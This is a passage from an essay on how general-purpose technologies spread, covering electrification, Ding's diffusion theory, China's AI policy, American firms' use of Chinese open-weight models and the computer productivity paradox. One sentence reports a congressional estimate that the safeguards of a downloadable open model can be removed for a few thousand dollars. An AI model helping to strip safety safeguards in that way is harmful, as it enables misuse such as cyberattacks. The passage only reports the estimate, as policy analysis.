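Electricity was also expensive at first, and many places had no supply. In 1909 manufacturers generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. Prices fell substantially after about 1914, once utilities had built large stations with steam turbines and connected them over wide areas. By 1919 manufacturers were buying the electricity for 57% of their motor capacity.

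David's other reason was that too few people knew how to design an electric factory. Architects and engineers had to learn from experience, and some utilities tried to help. Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend motors to manufacturers and provide engineers to install them free of charge.

Other countries offer a rough test of these reasons. British manufacturers electrified late but had caught up with American ones by the end of the 1930s. Japan had almost completed the change by 1930, and small electric motors let many of its workshops move directly from hand tools to powered machines. David and Wright think such countries electrified faster because they could copy methods Americans had developed by trial and error. This supports the idea that knowledge was scarce, but Britain also built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, so cheaper electricity could explain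 much of its progress.

### Evidence from counties and individual mills

David relied mainly on national figures, which can hide rapid change in places with good conditions. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, looked for such places in census data from 1890 to 1940. Early power lines could not carry electricity cheaply over long distances, so factories near a hydroelectric plant had a large advantage. Cheap power should have mattered more to industries that used a lot of it. The researchers therefore compared how the productivity gap between these industries and others changed in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant and in counties farther away.

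Comparing gaps in this way rules out many other explanations. Better transport in a county near a river should have helped all its industries, and an industry that was improving everywhere should have improved far from the dams as well.

By 1900, being close to hydropower had raised labour productivity in a fairly energy-intensive industry by 4% relative to a less energy-intensive one. By 1920 the advantage was 11%, and it stayed near that level until 1940. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, as earlier researchers had done, they found no clear benefit until 1930. They conclude that the main obstacle was the price or absence of electricity, not the difficulty of reorganising production. Factories near hydropower reorganised within about ten years, with more capital per worker, fewer craftsmen and a wider range of occupations.

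The study has census figures on electricity use by county and industry only for 1920, so it infers use in other years. The gain by 1900 is surprisingly large, given that electric motors then provided under 5% of factory power nationally. It is plausible only if factories near the dams were already far ahead of the rest in adopting electricity. The results measure one industry's gain relative to another's, so they can't show how much electricity added to national output.

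Damron used North Carolina manufacturers' reports to the state to study 714 individual cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, when the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Mills that switched increased their output per worker by about 10% compared with mills that did not. Damron followed the same mills over time, so the figure doesn't simply reflect some mills always having better managers, but it could still be distorted if mills hired better managers in the same year they electrified.

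The mills that ran entirely on electricity had about 11% higher output per worker than mills without it, while those that combined it with steam or water had almost no advantage. Extra machines and power explained little of the gain, and electrified mills were no more likely to run a night shift. Damron concludes that these mills must have rearranged their work, but he inferred this by ruling out alternatives because the reports did not describe factory layouts.

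Damron's evidence supports two of David's reasons. Most mills that opened after 1915 chose electricity from the start. Of the 136 that opened after 1919, only 19 did not use it, including three that had bought old factories and five in towns where no other mill had electricity. In other industries, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify than those much farther away. Access to capital mattered too, since corporations, which usually had more of it, electrified more often than individual owners.

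Learning therefore seems to explain less of the delay than David suggested. Where cheap electricity was available, factories began to benefit within about a decade, even though few people had experience with electric factories. By 1894, a cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, was running on alternating-current motors reportedly at least six times as powerful as any General Electric had built before. But most of the country had to wait for power stations, transmission lines and new factories, so David was right that the national effect came late.

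In the mills Damron studied, electrification raised the wages of the best-paid men by about 4.5% and of the best-paid women by about 3%, but did not change the lowest wages. Fiszbein and colleagues found that electricity increased employment in places and industries where firms were small, but raised productivity without adding jobs where firms were large. They suggest that large firms faced less competition and could keep their prices up when their costs fell, instead of selling more.

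### Samuel Insull and the holding companies

Motors made factory owners richer, but control of the electricity supply gave a few people influence over whole regions. The best known was Samuel Insull, who came from England in 1881 to be Edison's secretary and took over a Chicago utility in 1892. He bought up his rivals and merged many small systems into one.

Insull understood that a power station costs almost as much to own when it is idle as when it is busy. Suppose a station costs $100 a day to own and can produce 1,000 kilowatt-hours every hour. If customers want electricity only for four hours in the evening, each kilowatt-hour must cover 2.5 cents of that cost. If trams and factories keep the station busy for 16 hours, each must cover only about 0.6 cents. Insull cut prices to attract daytime customers. Having one company serve everybody helped make electricity cheaper, because it kept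 stations busy for longer and brought in enough business for Insull to build larger, more efficient ones.

A single supplier could also overcharge all its customers. In 1898 Insull proposed that states regulate electricity prices and protect each utility from competitors. Wisconsin and New York set up commissions to do this in 1907, and most states followed within about ten years. State regulation freed utilities from city councils, which had controlled the right to run wires along the streets. David and Wright say it helped bring investment into regional networks. The cheap power of the 1920s therefore depended on a political change as well as on turbines.

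Much of the money came through holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies. Suppose a local utility with $100 million in assets raised half of its money by selling bonds, a quarter by selling non-voting preferred shares, and a quarter by selling ordinary shares. A holding company could control it by buying just over half of the ordinary shares, for about $12.5 million. If that holding company had raised its own money in the same way, a second holding company could control both for about $1.6 million, and a third could control all of them for about $200,000. By 1932, 13 groups of holding companies controlled about three quarters of the privately owned electricity industry.

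These pyramids magnified losses as well as control. Suppose the utility earns $6 million a year and must pay $2.5 million in interest and $1.5 million to its preferred shareholders. Ordinary shareholders get the remaining $2 million. If earnings fall by a third, they get nothing, and the holding company can't pay the interest on its own bonds. Insull's largest holding company failed in 1932, during the Depression. His power stations in Chicago kept running, but many small investors lost their savings. Insull fled to Europe, but the authorities brought him back, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 1934.

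State commissions could do little about the holding companies. A commission could set the price a local utility charged, but a parent company in another state could bill that utility for management and engineering at inflated rates. The utility would then try to recover the money from its customers. In 1927 the Supreme Court also ruled that a state could not regulate the price of electricity that a company sold across state lines.

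President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to break up the pyramids. The utilities flooded Congress with telegrams opposing the plan, and a Senate investigation found that many were fake. Congress still passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in August 1935. The law required holding companies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets. It limited most groups to a single connected system and allowed no more than two layers of holding companies above a local utility.

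The companies challenged the law in court, and the Supreme Court did not uphold all its main provisions until 1946. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 by 1958. Congress repealed the law in 2005.

### Farms without power

In 1930 about 85% of American homes outside farms had electricity, but only about 10% of farms did. Many farm families still pumped water by hand and read by kerosene lamps, almost fifty years after Edison opened his New York station. The technology could have supplied them, but farms were far apart, and private utilities doubted that farmers would use enough electricity to pay for the lines.

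If a mile of line costs $1,500, each customer's share is $30 when it serves 50 houses in a town and $500 when it serves three farms. To recover $500 in ten years with an 8% return, a company would need about $75 a year from each farm before it charged for any electricity. Many farmers could not have paid that during the Depression.

Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in May 1935, and Congress made it permanent the next year. The agency expected to lend mainly to private utilities, but they showed little interest, and most of its loans went to cooperatives that farmers formed and owned. It also helped the cooperatives build cheaper lines with simple, standard designs. If a cooperative built the same mile for $900 and borrowed the money at 3% for 25 years, it would need only about $17 a year from each farm. About a third of farms had electricity by 1940 and more than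 three quarters by 1950.

Some utilities ran lines to the most prosperous farms in areas where cooperatives were planning to build. Farmers called these "spite lines" because they took away the customers a cooperative needed to make its other lines affordable. A company could therefore delay electricity for a whole district by building only a few miles of line.

### Ownership and access

Owning the technology brought wealth more reliably than power. Edison lost control of his manufacturing business in 1892, when a merger created General Electric. Owners of electrified factories earned higher profits but had no say over anyone else's supply. Insull owned only a small part of the equipment, but he influenced what millions of people paid for electricity and where new lines went. His authority came from votes in the few companies at the top of a pyramid of companies, and from local monopolies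 that state governments protected.

Congress weakened the holding companies without taking over their power stations, by changing the rules that let a few people control them. Most local utilities remained private and profitable. Governing access therefore gave more power over other people than owning generators did, but it still depended partly on ownership. The utilities used their money to fight the new rules, and the government succeeded only after a financial collapse had turned many voters and investors against the utilities.

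Control of access also mattered less to customers who had an alternative. Large manufacturers could build their own power stations, and many did, so Detroit Edison had to win their business with free engineering and loaned motors. Farmers could buy a small generator or a windmill that charged batteries, but neither was a good substitute for a power line. When the utility refused to build a line, most farm families went without one until the government lent them the money to build their own.

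## Why technological leaders did not always become the leading powers

British and Japanese manufacturers electrified quickly once Americans had learned how to lay out an electric factory. Developing a technology first therefore doesn't guarantee a lasting lead over countries that copy it. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country overtakes its rivals by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than they do. It need not invent the technology or dominate the newest industry.

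### The rival theory

Political scientists such as George Modelski and William Thompson explain the rise of great powers by their command of new, fast-growing industries, which they call leading sectors. Firms in the country that pioneers such an industry have few competitors, so they can charge much more than their costs. Suppose foreigners pay $100 million for dyes that cost $60 million to make. The other $40 million can fund research that extends the firms' lead, and the government can tax it to build warships. These monopoly profits last only until foreign firms learn to make the dyes, so a state that wants to stay ahead must guard its secrets and enter the next industry early too.

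Ding's main objection is that new industries are small. If an industry makes up 3% of the economy and its productivity grows by 10% a year, it adds only 0.3 percentage points to national growth. A general-purpose technology that raises productivity by 1% a year across 70% of the economy adds 0.7 points, and its benefits don't disappear when other countries copy it.

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
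|---|---|---|
| When a technology matters most | Soon after its invention, before rivals copy it | Decades later, when most industries use it |
| Where growth appears | In a few new industries | Across the economy |
| What a country needs most | Top scientists and firms, and ways to keep secrets | Many engineers who can apply the technology |

Often one country both leads a new industry and uses the technology most widely, so its rise fits either theory. Ding therefore looks for evidence in the timing and breadth of growth, and in cases where one country led a new industry while another used a technology more widely.

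### Britain in the first Industrial Revolution

Leading-sector theory explains Britain's rise by its dominance of cotton, the outstanding new industry of the late eighteenth century, while Ding explains it by how widely Britain spread machinery and the factory system.

The timing favours Ding's account. Cotton production grew very rapidly before 1800, but British output per worker grew slowly until about 1840, and steam had its largest effect even later.

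Historians disagree about how many British industries became much more efficient during the Industrial Revolution. In 1997 the economic historian Peter Temin argued that many did, because Britain exported a wide range of manufactured goods, including hats, buttons and hardware. If only cotton, iron and a few other industries had improved, he reasoned, Britain should have imported most other manufactures. Crafts and his colleague Knick Harley replied that a growing population needed imported food, and Britain had to export manufactures of all kinds to pay for it, even those it had not learned to make much more efficiently.

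Ding stresses Britain's large number of working mechanics and engineers. France's scientists were at least as good as Britain's, and its École Polytechnique gave a small elite an excellent mathematical education. Britain had apprenticeships, engineering societies and, from the 1820s, mechanics' institutes, which offered evening lectures to working people. The institutes probably contributed less than their name suggests, because many of those attending were clerks. Most of the men who built and repaired the machines had already trained as apprentices.

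### The United States and Germany before 1914

By 1914 German firms made well over three quarters of the world's synthetic dyes and German universities led the world in chemistry, so leading-sector theorists often use Germany's rise as a model case. But by then the United States, which imported most of its dyes, had become the world's largest and most productive major economy.

Ding credits machine tools for America's lead by 1914. They cut metal parts so precisely that the parts were interchangeable, and factories no longer needed skilled workers to file each piece into shape. American government armouries developed the method for guns. Manufacturers then used it for sewing machines, bicycles, typewriters and cars, often buying tools from the same few makers, who carried solutions from one industry to the next. Electricity can't explain America's lead by 1914, since factories gained most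 from it in the 1920s.

The United States also trained many engineers. From 1862 the federal government gave states land to fund colleges that taught engineering and farming. Engineers' associations agreed on common sizes for screws and other parts, so a mechanic could move between industries without relearning the basics.

The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, in 1990 dollars, show how far productivity accounts for the result.

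| | United States | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person, 1870 | $2,445 | $1,839 | $3,190 |
| Output per person, 1913 | $5,301 | $3,648 | $4,921 |
| Population, 1870 | 40 million | 39 million | 31 million |
| Population, 1913 | 98 million | 65 million | 46 million |

Output per person grew by 1.8% a year in the United States, 1.6% in Germany and 1.0% in Britain. If American output per person had grown only at the German rate, the American economy would still have been about twice the size of Germany's in 1913, because the American population had grown so much faster. Wider use of machine tools therefore explains little of the American lead over Germany in total output, although well-paid factory jobs helped attract immigrants.

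Natural resources and market size further complicate the explanation. The economic historian Gavin Wright found that American manufactured exports in this period relied increasingly on the country's abundant minerals. American firms could also sell to a huge market without tariffs, which made it worthwhile to buy expensive machines that produced thousands of identical parts.

Stephen Broadberry's comparison of productivity by industry also challenges Ding's account. American factories were already about twice as productive per worker as British ones around 1870, and the ratio changed little before 1914. The United States overtook Britain mainly by moving people off farms and improving services. Ding could answer that the armouries' methods were decades old by 1870, and that the reapers used on farms and the typewriters used in offices were made with machine tools. That would preserve his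 point about breadth, but not his claim that the spread of machine-based manufacturing explains when the United States overtook Britain.

### Japan and the United States

In the late 1980s Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and made about half of the world's semiconductors. Leading-sector theory gave Americans good reason to expect Japan to overtake them, but Japan never did. In the late 1990s American productivity grew faster while Japan stagnated. Ding attributes this to American firms' wider use of computers, particularly in services. American universities had set up many computer science degrees early, so banks, shops and hospitals could hire people who could write software.

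In a discussion of the book, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen argue that Japan's case strongly supports Ding because the expected change of leadership did not happen. A defender of leading-sector theory could reply that Japan lost its lead too soon for the theory to apply. By about 1993 American firms had regained first place in semiconductors, and Korean firms were taking over memory chips. Japanese share and land prices had also collapsed from 1990, leaving the country's banks with bad loans for years. It is therefore hard to say how much better Japan would have done with more programmers.

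David Kang, another contributor, thinks Japan was too small. He puts its population at about a third of America's, but Ding points out that it was about half. Japan would still have needed twice America's output per person to match America's total output. Ding answers that total output exaggerates the power of large, poor countries, which must spend much of their output on welfare and keeping order at home. He prefers the political scientist Michael Beckley's measure, which multiplies a country's total output by its output per person.

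By Ding's figures, Japan peaked in the early 1990s at 71% of American total output and about 85% of American output per person. That gives Japan a score of 0.60 if the United States scores 1. China now has about 65% of American total output but four times as many people, so its output per person is about 16% of America's and its score is 0.10. Ding concludes that China has further to go than Japan had.

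The comparison depends heavily on how we convert output into a common currency. With half of America's population and 85% of its output per person, Japan should have had an economy about 43% as large. The 71% figure must therefore use a different conversion, presumably the very strong yen of the time. If we instead adjust for what money buys in each country, Japan's peak score falls to about 0.36, while China's economy is about 1.3 times the size of America's and its score is about 0.42. By that measure, China is already a stronger challenger than Japan ever was.

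### Ordinary engineers and elite scientists

Ding's emphasis on training follows from how a general-purpose technology spreads. One laboratory can invent a machine tool or a programming language and publish the details, but someone has to adapt it to every factory, hospital and shop. Suppose a country has 10,000 factories to convert. A hundred brilliant engineers who can each convert four a year would take 25 years, while 2,000 ordinary engineers who can each convert one every two years would take ten.

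His advice to governments, as Wellisz (2024) summarises it in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, is to train large pools of engineers and worry less about exclusive control of the latest inventions. This fits Patel's claim that intelligence benefits societies more than individuals. Foreigners can easily copy a nation's best ideas, since a chemist in Ohio can read a German journal, but it is much harder for them to copy an entire workforce that knows how to use those ideas. On this account, intelligence does bring power, but the number of people who have a moderate amount of it matters more than how much the most intelligent people have.

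Ding also compared a larger group of countries and found that those with better training in software engineering used computers more widely. This comparison doesn't rely on the three famous historical cases, but wealth could explain the result, since rich countries can more easily afford both computers and universities. It also tests only the link between skills and diffusion. The evidence that diffusion leads to power still comes from the historical cases.

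Wei and Solingen find Ding vague about which institutions produce the right skills. If we identify good training only by whether a technology later spread, Ding's explanation is circular. Ding accepts that the institutions have changed, from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but says their purpose has stayed the same. That is reasonable as history, but it gives an education minister little guidance on which courses to fund.

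Daniel Drezner similarly objects that a government can't prepare for a general-purpose technology if people recognise it only in hindsight. Ding replies that researchers can sometimes spot one early, for instance by counting how many different kinds of patent mention it. Drezner also says the theory leaves out politics, although some people always lose from a new technology and may try to stop it. Ding suggests that support for diffusion is weak because its benefits are spread thinly, while a favoured industry has a few large winners who will lobby for it.

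### The atomic bomb

A narrow technological lead can matter far more in war than in trade. Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium atom in December 1938, but the United States built the first atomic bombs. The bomb project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion, less than 1% of American spending on the war. In August 1945 American aircraft destroyed most of Hiroshima with one bomb and much of Nagasaki with another, and Japan announced its surrender six days after the second attack.

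Ding's theory gives no reason to expect this. Nuclear technology had not spread through the American economy, and no nuclear power station had been built yet. The United States had a few bombs that its enemy could not match with any of its own. On a smaller scale, the steamer Nemesis likewise helped Britain defeat China before steam had done much for British productivity.

Historians still disagree about whether the atomic bombs or the Soviet declaration of war, which came between the two attacks, did more to bring about Japan's surrender. The United States also could not use its nuclear monopoly to make its rivals obey. Before the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, Soviet forces had blockaded West Berlin for almost a year and the Chinese communists had nearly won their civil war.

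Broad industrial skill also helped decide who got the bomb first. The Americans needed thousands of machinists, electricians and chemical engineers for the enormous plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Germany had much of the scientific knowledge but never committed comparable industrial resources. The spread of older technologies therefore helped the United States build the weapon, but the weapon itself did not have to spread to be effective.

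In testimony to a congressional commission, Ding (2023) acknowledged that his theory is about long-term economic growth, and that measures of innovation may be the right ones for other sources of influence, such as prestige. He and Allan Dafoe have also extended the theory to war in *Engines of Power* (2021), which argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity transform armed forces gradually, as many uses build up. This is a good description of radios, searchlights and electric motors in ships, but it doesn't cover a weapon that can destroy a city by itself.

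### China's plans to spread AI

When Ding applied his theory to AI, he expected the United States to do better than China. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024), he argued that forecasts of Chinese dominance relied too much on patents, scientific papers and research spending. He thought China, like the Soviet Union in the 1960s, was much worse at using technology than at inventing it. In an article for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), he pointed out that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt digital factories, industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software.

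In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), China's cabinet, the State Council, set out a policy that looks much like Ding's advice. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Chinese policymakers want AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can match people at almost any mental task.

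The headline targets are for a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) makes clear that these rates refer to AI agents and "intelligent terminals", not to the share of firms using AI. Such terminals include AI-equipped phones and computers, and companies shipped more than 100 million of them in the first half of 2026. The country could therefore get much closer to the target just by people replacing their old phones, without any factory changing how it works.

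Other plans are more specific. Under one for manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University), 1,000 firms are to be selected as models for others. Another plan's target is to have AI development platforms in more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028, according to *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

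Official progress reports are hard to interpret. On 1 December 2026, Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) quoted the national planning agency as putting AI penetration in key industries at over 80%. A day later, Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) quoted an industry ministry official as putting AI use among major manufacturers at over 30%. Both figures could be true if, for example, the planning agency counts any use anywhere in an industry. Victor Seow, a historian who also reviewed Ding's book, had warned that governments choose what counts as successful adoption and tend to overstate it in their accounts.

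Independent surveys don't agree either. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares three of them in *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. The software company SAS ran the first with Coleman Parkes Research, and McKinsey and Microsoft produced the others.

| Survey | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| SAS, July 2024: organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
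| McKinsey, March 2025: organisations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025: working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The spread of robots is the clearest change since Ding first described the diffusion deficit. China had about 2,027,000 factory robots in 2024 and the United States about 394,000. China also has several times as many factory workers, so the difference per worker is much smaller. American firms are still well ahead in cloud computing, which makes it easier to add AI to office work.

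The United States and China may be spreading AI through different sectors. A RAND study of 1,181 AI developers, which Zhou (2026) reproduces in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, found that American developers concentrate on software, healthcare, scientific research and cybersecurity. Chinese developers more often work in robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing and energy. Ding expects the contest to last for decades, and in a South China Morning Post interview, reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), he explained why he thinks diffusion will decide it.

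### American companies and Chinese models

Many American companies are adopting AI by using Chinese models. Chinese developers publish many of their best models as open weights, so anyone can download the numbers set during a model's training, adapt the model and run it on their own computers. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China reported that American businesses, from start-ups to the largest corporations, were increasingly adopting these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

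*US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports the committees' examples. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The food delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an outside developer identified the Moonshot model.

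The committees' Republican chairmen compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, and to develop American open models instead. A bill to develop such models was already advancing in Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Nearly 200 start-ups had written to the government to oppose restrictions, and *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026), in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper People's Daily, welcomed their letter.

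The companies' evidence suggests that China has gained little power over them so far. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no contract with them. DoorDash thought it would need six months to replace one model but could switch models almost at once for most other uses. Unlike a utility, which could refuse to run a power line to a farm, a developer can't turn off a model that a customer has already downloaded, though it could refuse to share the next version. The committees report that some new licences require large users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A hidden flaw in a model would also be dangerous no matter who owned the servers.

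American developers mostly sell access to models that run on computers they control, which makes it easier for them and their government to deny access. On 12 June 2026, according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026), the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, and the company had to disable both worldwide. Days later the Chinese company Zhipu released an open model that was nearly as good, and its shares rose by as much as 48%. Cutting off access in this way gives foreign customers a reason to prefer open models, which can't be taken away from them.

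### The size of the American lead

American companies still have the most capable models. On 3 December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed one. In October Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

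The House committees say nobody should still assume that China is safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their main evidence is that in September a new open model from Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is close to six, so this is weak evidence that the gap has closed. The more serious problem is that anyone can download Zhipu's model and, by the committees' estimate, remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

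The chairmen also accuse Chinese developers of using fake accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them. Someone who accepts the leading-sector theory would try hard to stop this, because the leader's profits depend on keeping rivals out. Ding thinks American policymakers already worry too much about leaks. He would rather they stopped turning away Chinese students, many of whom could become AI engineers in the United States.

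If AI takes twenty years to spread through the economy, a lead of three to six months matters very little, and Ding is probably right about where governments should put their effort. Cyberattacks are different because an attacker needs only one vulnerability that the defender hasn't fixed. If only one government had the best model for five months, it could break into many systems in that time, whether or not its factories and hospitals had learned to use AI.

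## Computers and the missing productivity gains

Ding explains America's lead over Japan in the late 1990s by how widely American firms used computers. Ten years earlier, economists had struggled to find any effect of computers on the American economy. Robert Solow, who had pioneered the standard method for working out where economic growth comes from, wrote in the New York Times Book Review in July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the Solow paradox.

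Computers were spreading. In one sample of American businesses, about 40% invested in computers in 1977 and more than 80% did so by the late 1990s, according to The New York Review of Books. The share of workers who used a computer rose from a quarter in 1987 to a half about ten years later. Yet labour productivity was growing much more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s.

| Period | Yearly growth of US output per hour |
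|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 3.4% |
| 1973–1995 | about 1.4% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% |
| 2005–2016 | 1.3% |

The first figure comes from *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology. The second is approximate and is based on Oliner and Sichel's (2000) remark, in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, that growth after 1995 was nearly double the average of the previous 25 years. The last two come from a paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, which Wladawsky-Berger (2018) quotes. The series differ a little in coverage, but the changes in growth are large. Output per hour doubles in about 21 years at 3.4% annual growth, compared with about 50 years at 1.4%.

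The productivity slowdown began when few firms had computers, and economists still disagree about what caused it. Solow's puzzle was why computers had not reversed it.

### A small part of the capital stock

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, thought people had expected too much of computers. They first made this case in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994), using growth accounting, the method that Crafts later applied to steam. In the early 1990s the stock of computer hardware, adjusted for quality, grew by about 17% a year, but it earned only 1.4% of business income. Multiplying the two gives hardware's contribution to growth, about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

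That share is low, even though firms were buying computers eagerly, because computers soon become obsolete. Bakos (1998), in *The Productivity Payoff of Computers*, cites an estimate that information technology made up 30% of new business investment. Suppose a firm spends $30 a year on computers that last four years and $70 a year on buildings and machines that last thirty. It will end up with $120 worth of computers, at purchase prices, and $2,100 worth of everything else, so computers will make up only about 5% of its capital despite being 30% of its yearly investment.

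Nobody can observe how much income a computer earns, so Oliner and Sichel had to infer it. They assumed that firms buy each kind of equipment until all kinds earn the same return after covering depreciation and falling prices. On that assumption, a personal computer in 1997 had to earn about 68% of its value in a year, or $1,360 on a $2,000 machine. That was made up of a 4% return, 30% for depreciation and 34% for the computer's falling price. The assumption is a serious limitation because it rules out what many sceptics suspected, that firms were wasting their money.

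When Oliner and Sichel added software and communication equipment, the total contribution to output growth came to about half a percentage point a year from 1974 to 1995. Crafts estimated that steam added 0.41 points a year to growth in output per worker at its peak. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but computers may have contributed about as much in the years of the paradox as steam did in its best two decades.

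After 1995, firms bought computers much faster, and labour productivity growth rose from about 1.6% a year in the first half of the 1990s to nearly 2.7% in the second. Oliner and Sichel attributed almost half a percentage point of this increase to the growing use of information technology and another quarter of a point to more efficient production of computers and chips, together about two thirds of the acceleration. The timing supports their explanation, since the large effect came once firms had accumulated a large stock of computers.

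The economist Robert Gordon interpreted the same boom differently. He calculated that computer makers' productivity growth had risen from 25.1% to 35.1% a year, while their share of output had risen from 0.9% to 1.5%. Multiplying the growth rate by the share in each period gives contributions to national productivity growth of about 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points, an increase of 0.3. In 1999 Gordon thought this was all of the lasting improvement, after allowing for the business cycle and for changes in how statisticians measured prices. On that view, computers had not produced a lasting rise in productivity growth among the businesses that bought them.

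Gordon raised his estimate of the improvement to about 0.5 points when revised data came out, which left some room for gains elsewhere. Productivity also kept growing during the recession of 2001, so the boom was not due only to a strong economy. But his calculation illustrates how a technology can raise national productivity through the industry that makes it, even if its users hardly benefit.

### Uncounted output

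Perhaps computers were already making people better off in ways that statisticians could not see. Economists had long complained about the figures for service industries, which bought many computers. For example, a bank that installs cash machines lets its customers withdraw money at midnight, but if it charges nothing extra, the official figures may show no increase in output.

Overlooking some output lowers measured growth only if the overlooked share rises. If statisticians miss 10% of output every year, they understate its level but still measure its growth rate correctly. If the share they miss rises from 5% to 10% over ten years, they understate growth by about half a percentage point a year.

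It is hard to establish whether mismeasurement did grow, because statisticians missed a lot in earlier periods too. In *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?* (2025), a conversation between Paul Krugman and Brynjolfsson, Krugman gives the example of public health, which improved enormously in the first half of the twentieth century without much effect on measured output. Brynjolfsson, who has spent years trying to put a value on free digital services, says he has come to think mismeasurement is not the whole explanation, and perhaps not even the largest part. According to *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018), a 2017 paper by Syverson reached a similar conclusion about the later slowdown.

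The boom counts against this explanation of Solow's original puzzle. Measured growth rose sharply after 1995, even though services had not suddenly become easy to measure. Oliner and Sichel had already adjusted their data for the main changes in how the government measured consumer prices.

### The same computers in different firms

National figures combine firms that used computers well with firms that used them badly, so Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt looked at individual companies. In their 2000 paper *Beyond Computation*, they reported that well before the national boom, firms with more information technology were already more productive. How much a firm gained depended heavily on what else it changed, much as a factory gained more from electric motors once its managers rearranged the floor.

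One of their cases was a medical products manufacturer that bought computer-controlled machinery so it could make a wider variety of goods. Its workers kept following the rules they had learned on the old machines. One explained that the key to productivity was to avoid stopping a machine to change products, even though the company had bought the new machines because they could change products quickly. Management eventually moved the equipment to a new site with hand-picked young employees who had not learned the old habits. Productivity rose so much that managers had the windows painted black to stop competitors looking in.

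Larger studies point the same way. In *Strength in Numbers*, Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Kim surveyed 179 large listed companies about how far they based decisions on data. The companies that did this most had output and productivity 5% to 6% higher than expected given their other investments and their use of information technology. Successful firms might have more money to spend on analysts, so the researchers used statistical methods designed to separate cause from effect, and the result held. Because the figure excludes what the computers achieved by themselves, it is a fair measure of what management added.

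The most persuasive evidence comes from British workplaces that changed owners. Productivity growth accelerated in the United States after 1995 but not in Europe, although European firms could buy the same computers. In *Americans Do I.T. Better*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) asked whether the difference came from America itself or from American firms. They found that American-owned multinationals in Europe got more out of information technology than other multinationals, especially in the industries behind the American boom.

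To check whether American companies had simply bought the best British workplaces, Bloom and his co-authors followed workplaces through takeovers. The productivity of a workplace's computers rose after an American multinational took it over, but not after a multinational from another country took over a workplace that had looked similar beforehand. Because the staff, customers and employment laws were still British, management is the most likely explanation. The comparison can't fully rule out that American buyers were better at spotting workplaces that were about to improve.

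When the researchers added a survey of management practices in several European countries, they traced most of the American advantage to tougher "people management", which covers how a firm promotes, rewards, hires and fires employees.

These studies show that reorganisation mattered, but not how long it should take a whole economy. Michael Kiley, another Federal Reserve economist, tried to account for its costs by assuming that each new computer disrupts the firm that installs it. He concluded that computers had reduced growth since the mid-1970s and would keep doing so until firms slowed their purchases, after which computers would add about half a percentage point a year to growth. Oliner and Sichel objected that firms must keep paying for training and support for as long as they use computers, so these costs would not fall as much as Kiley's model required once purchases slowed.

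### The productivity J-curve

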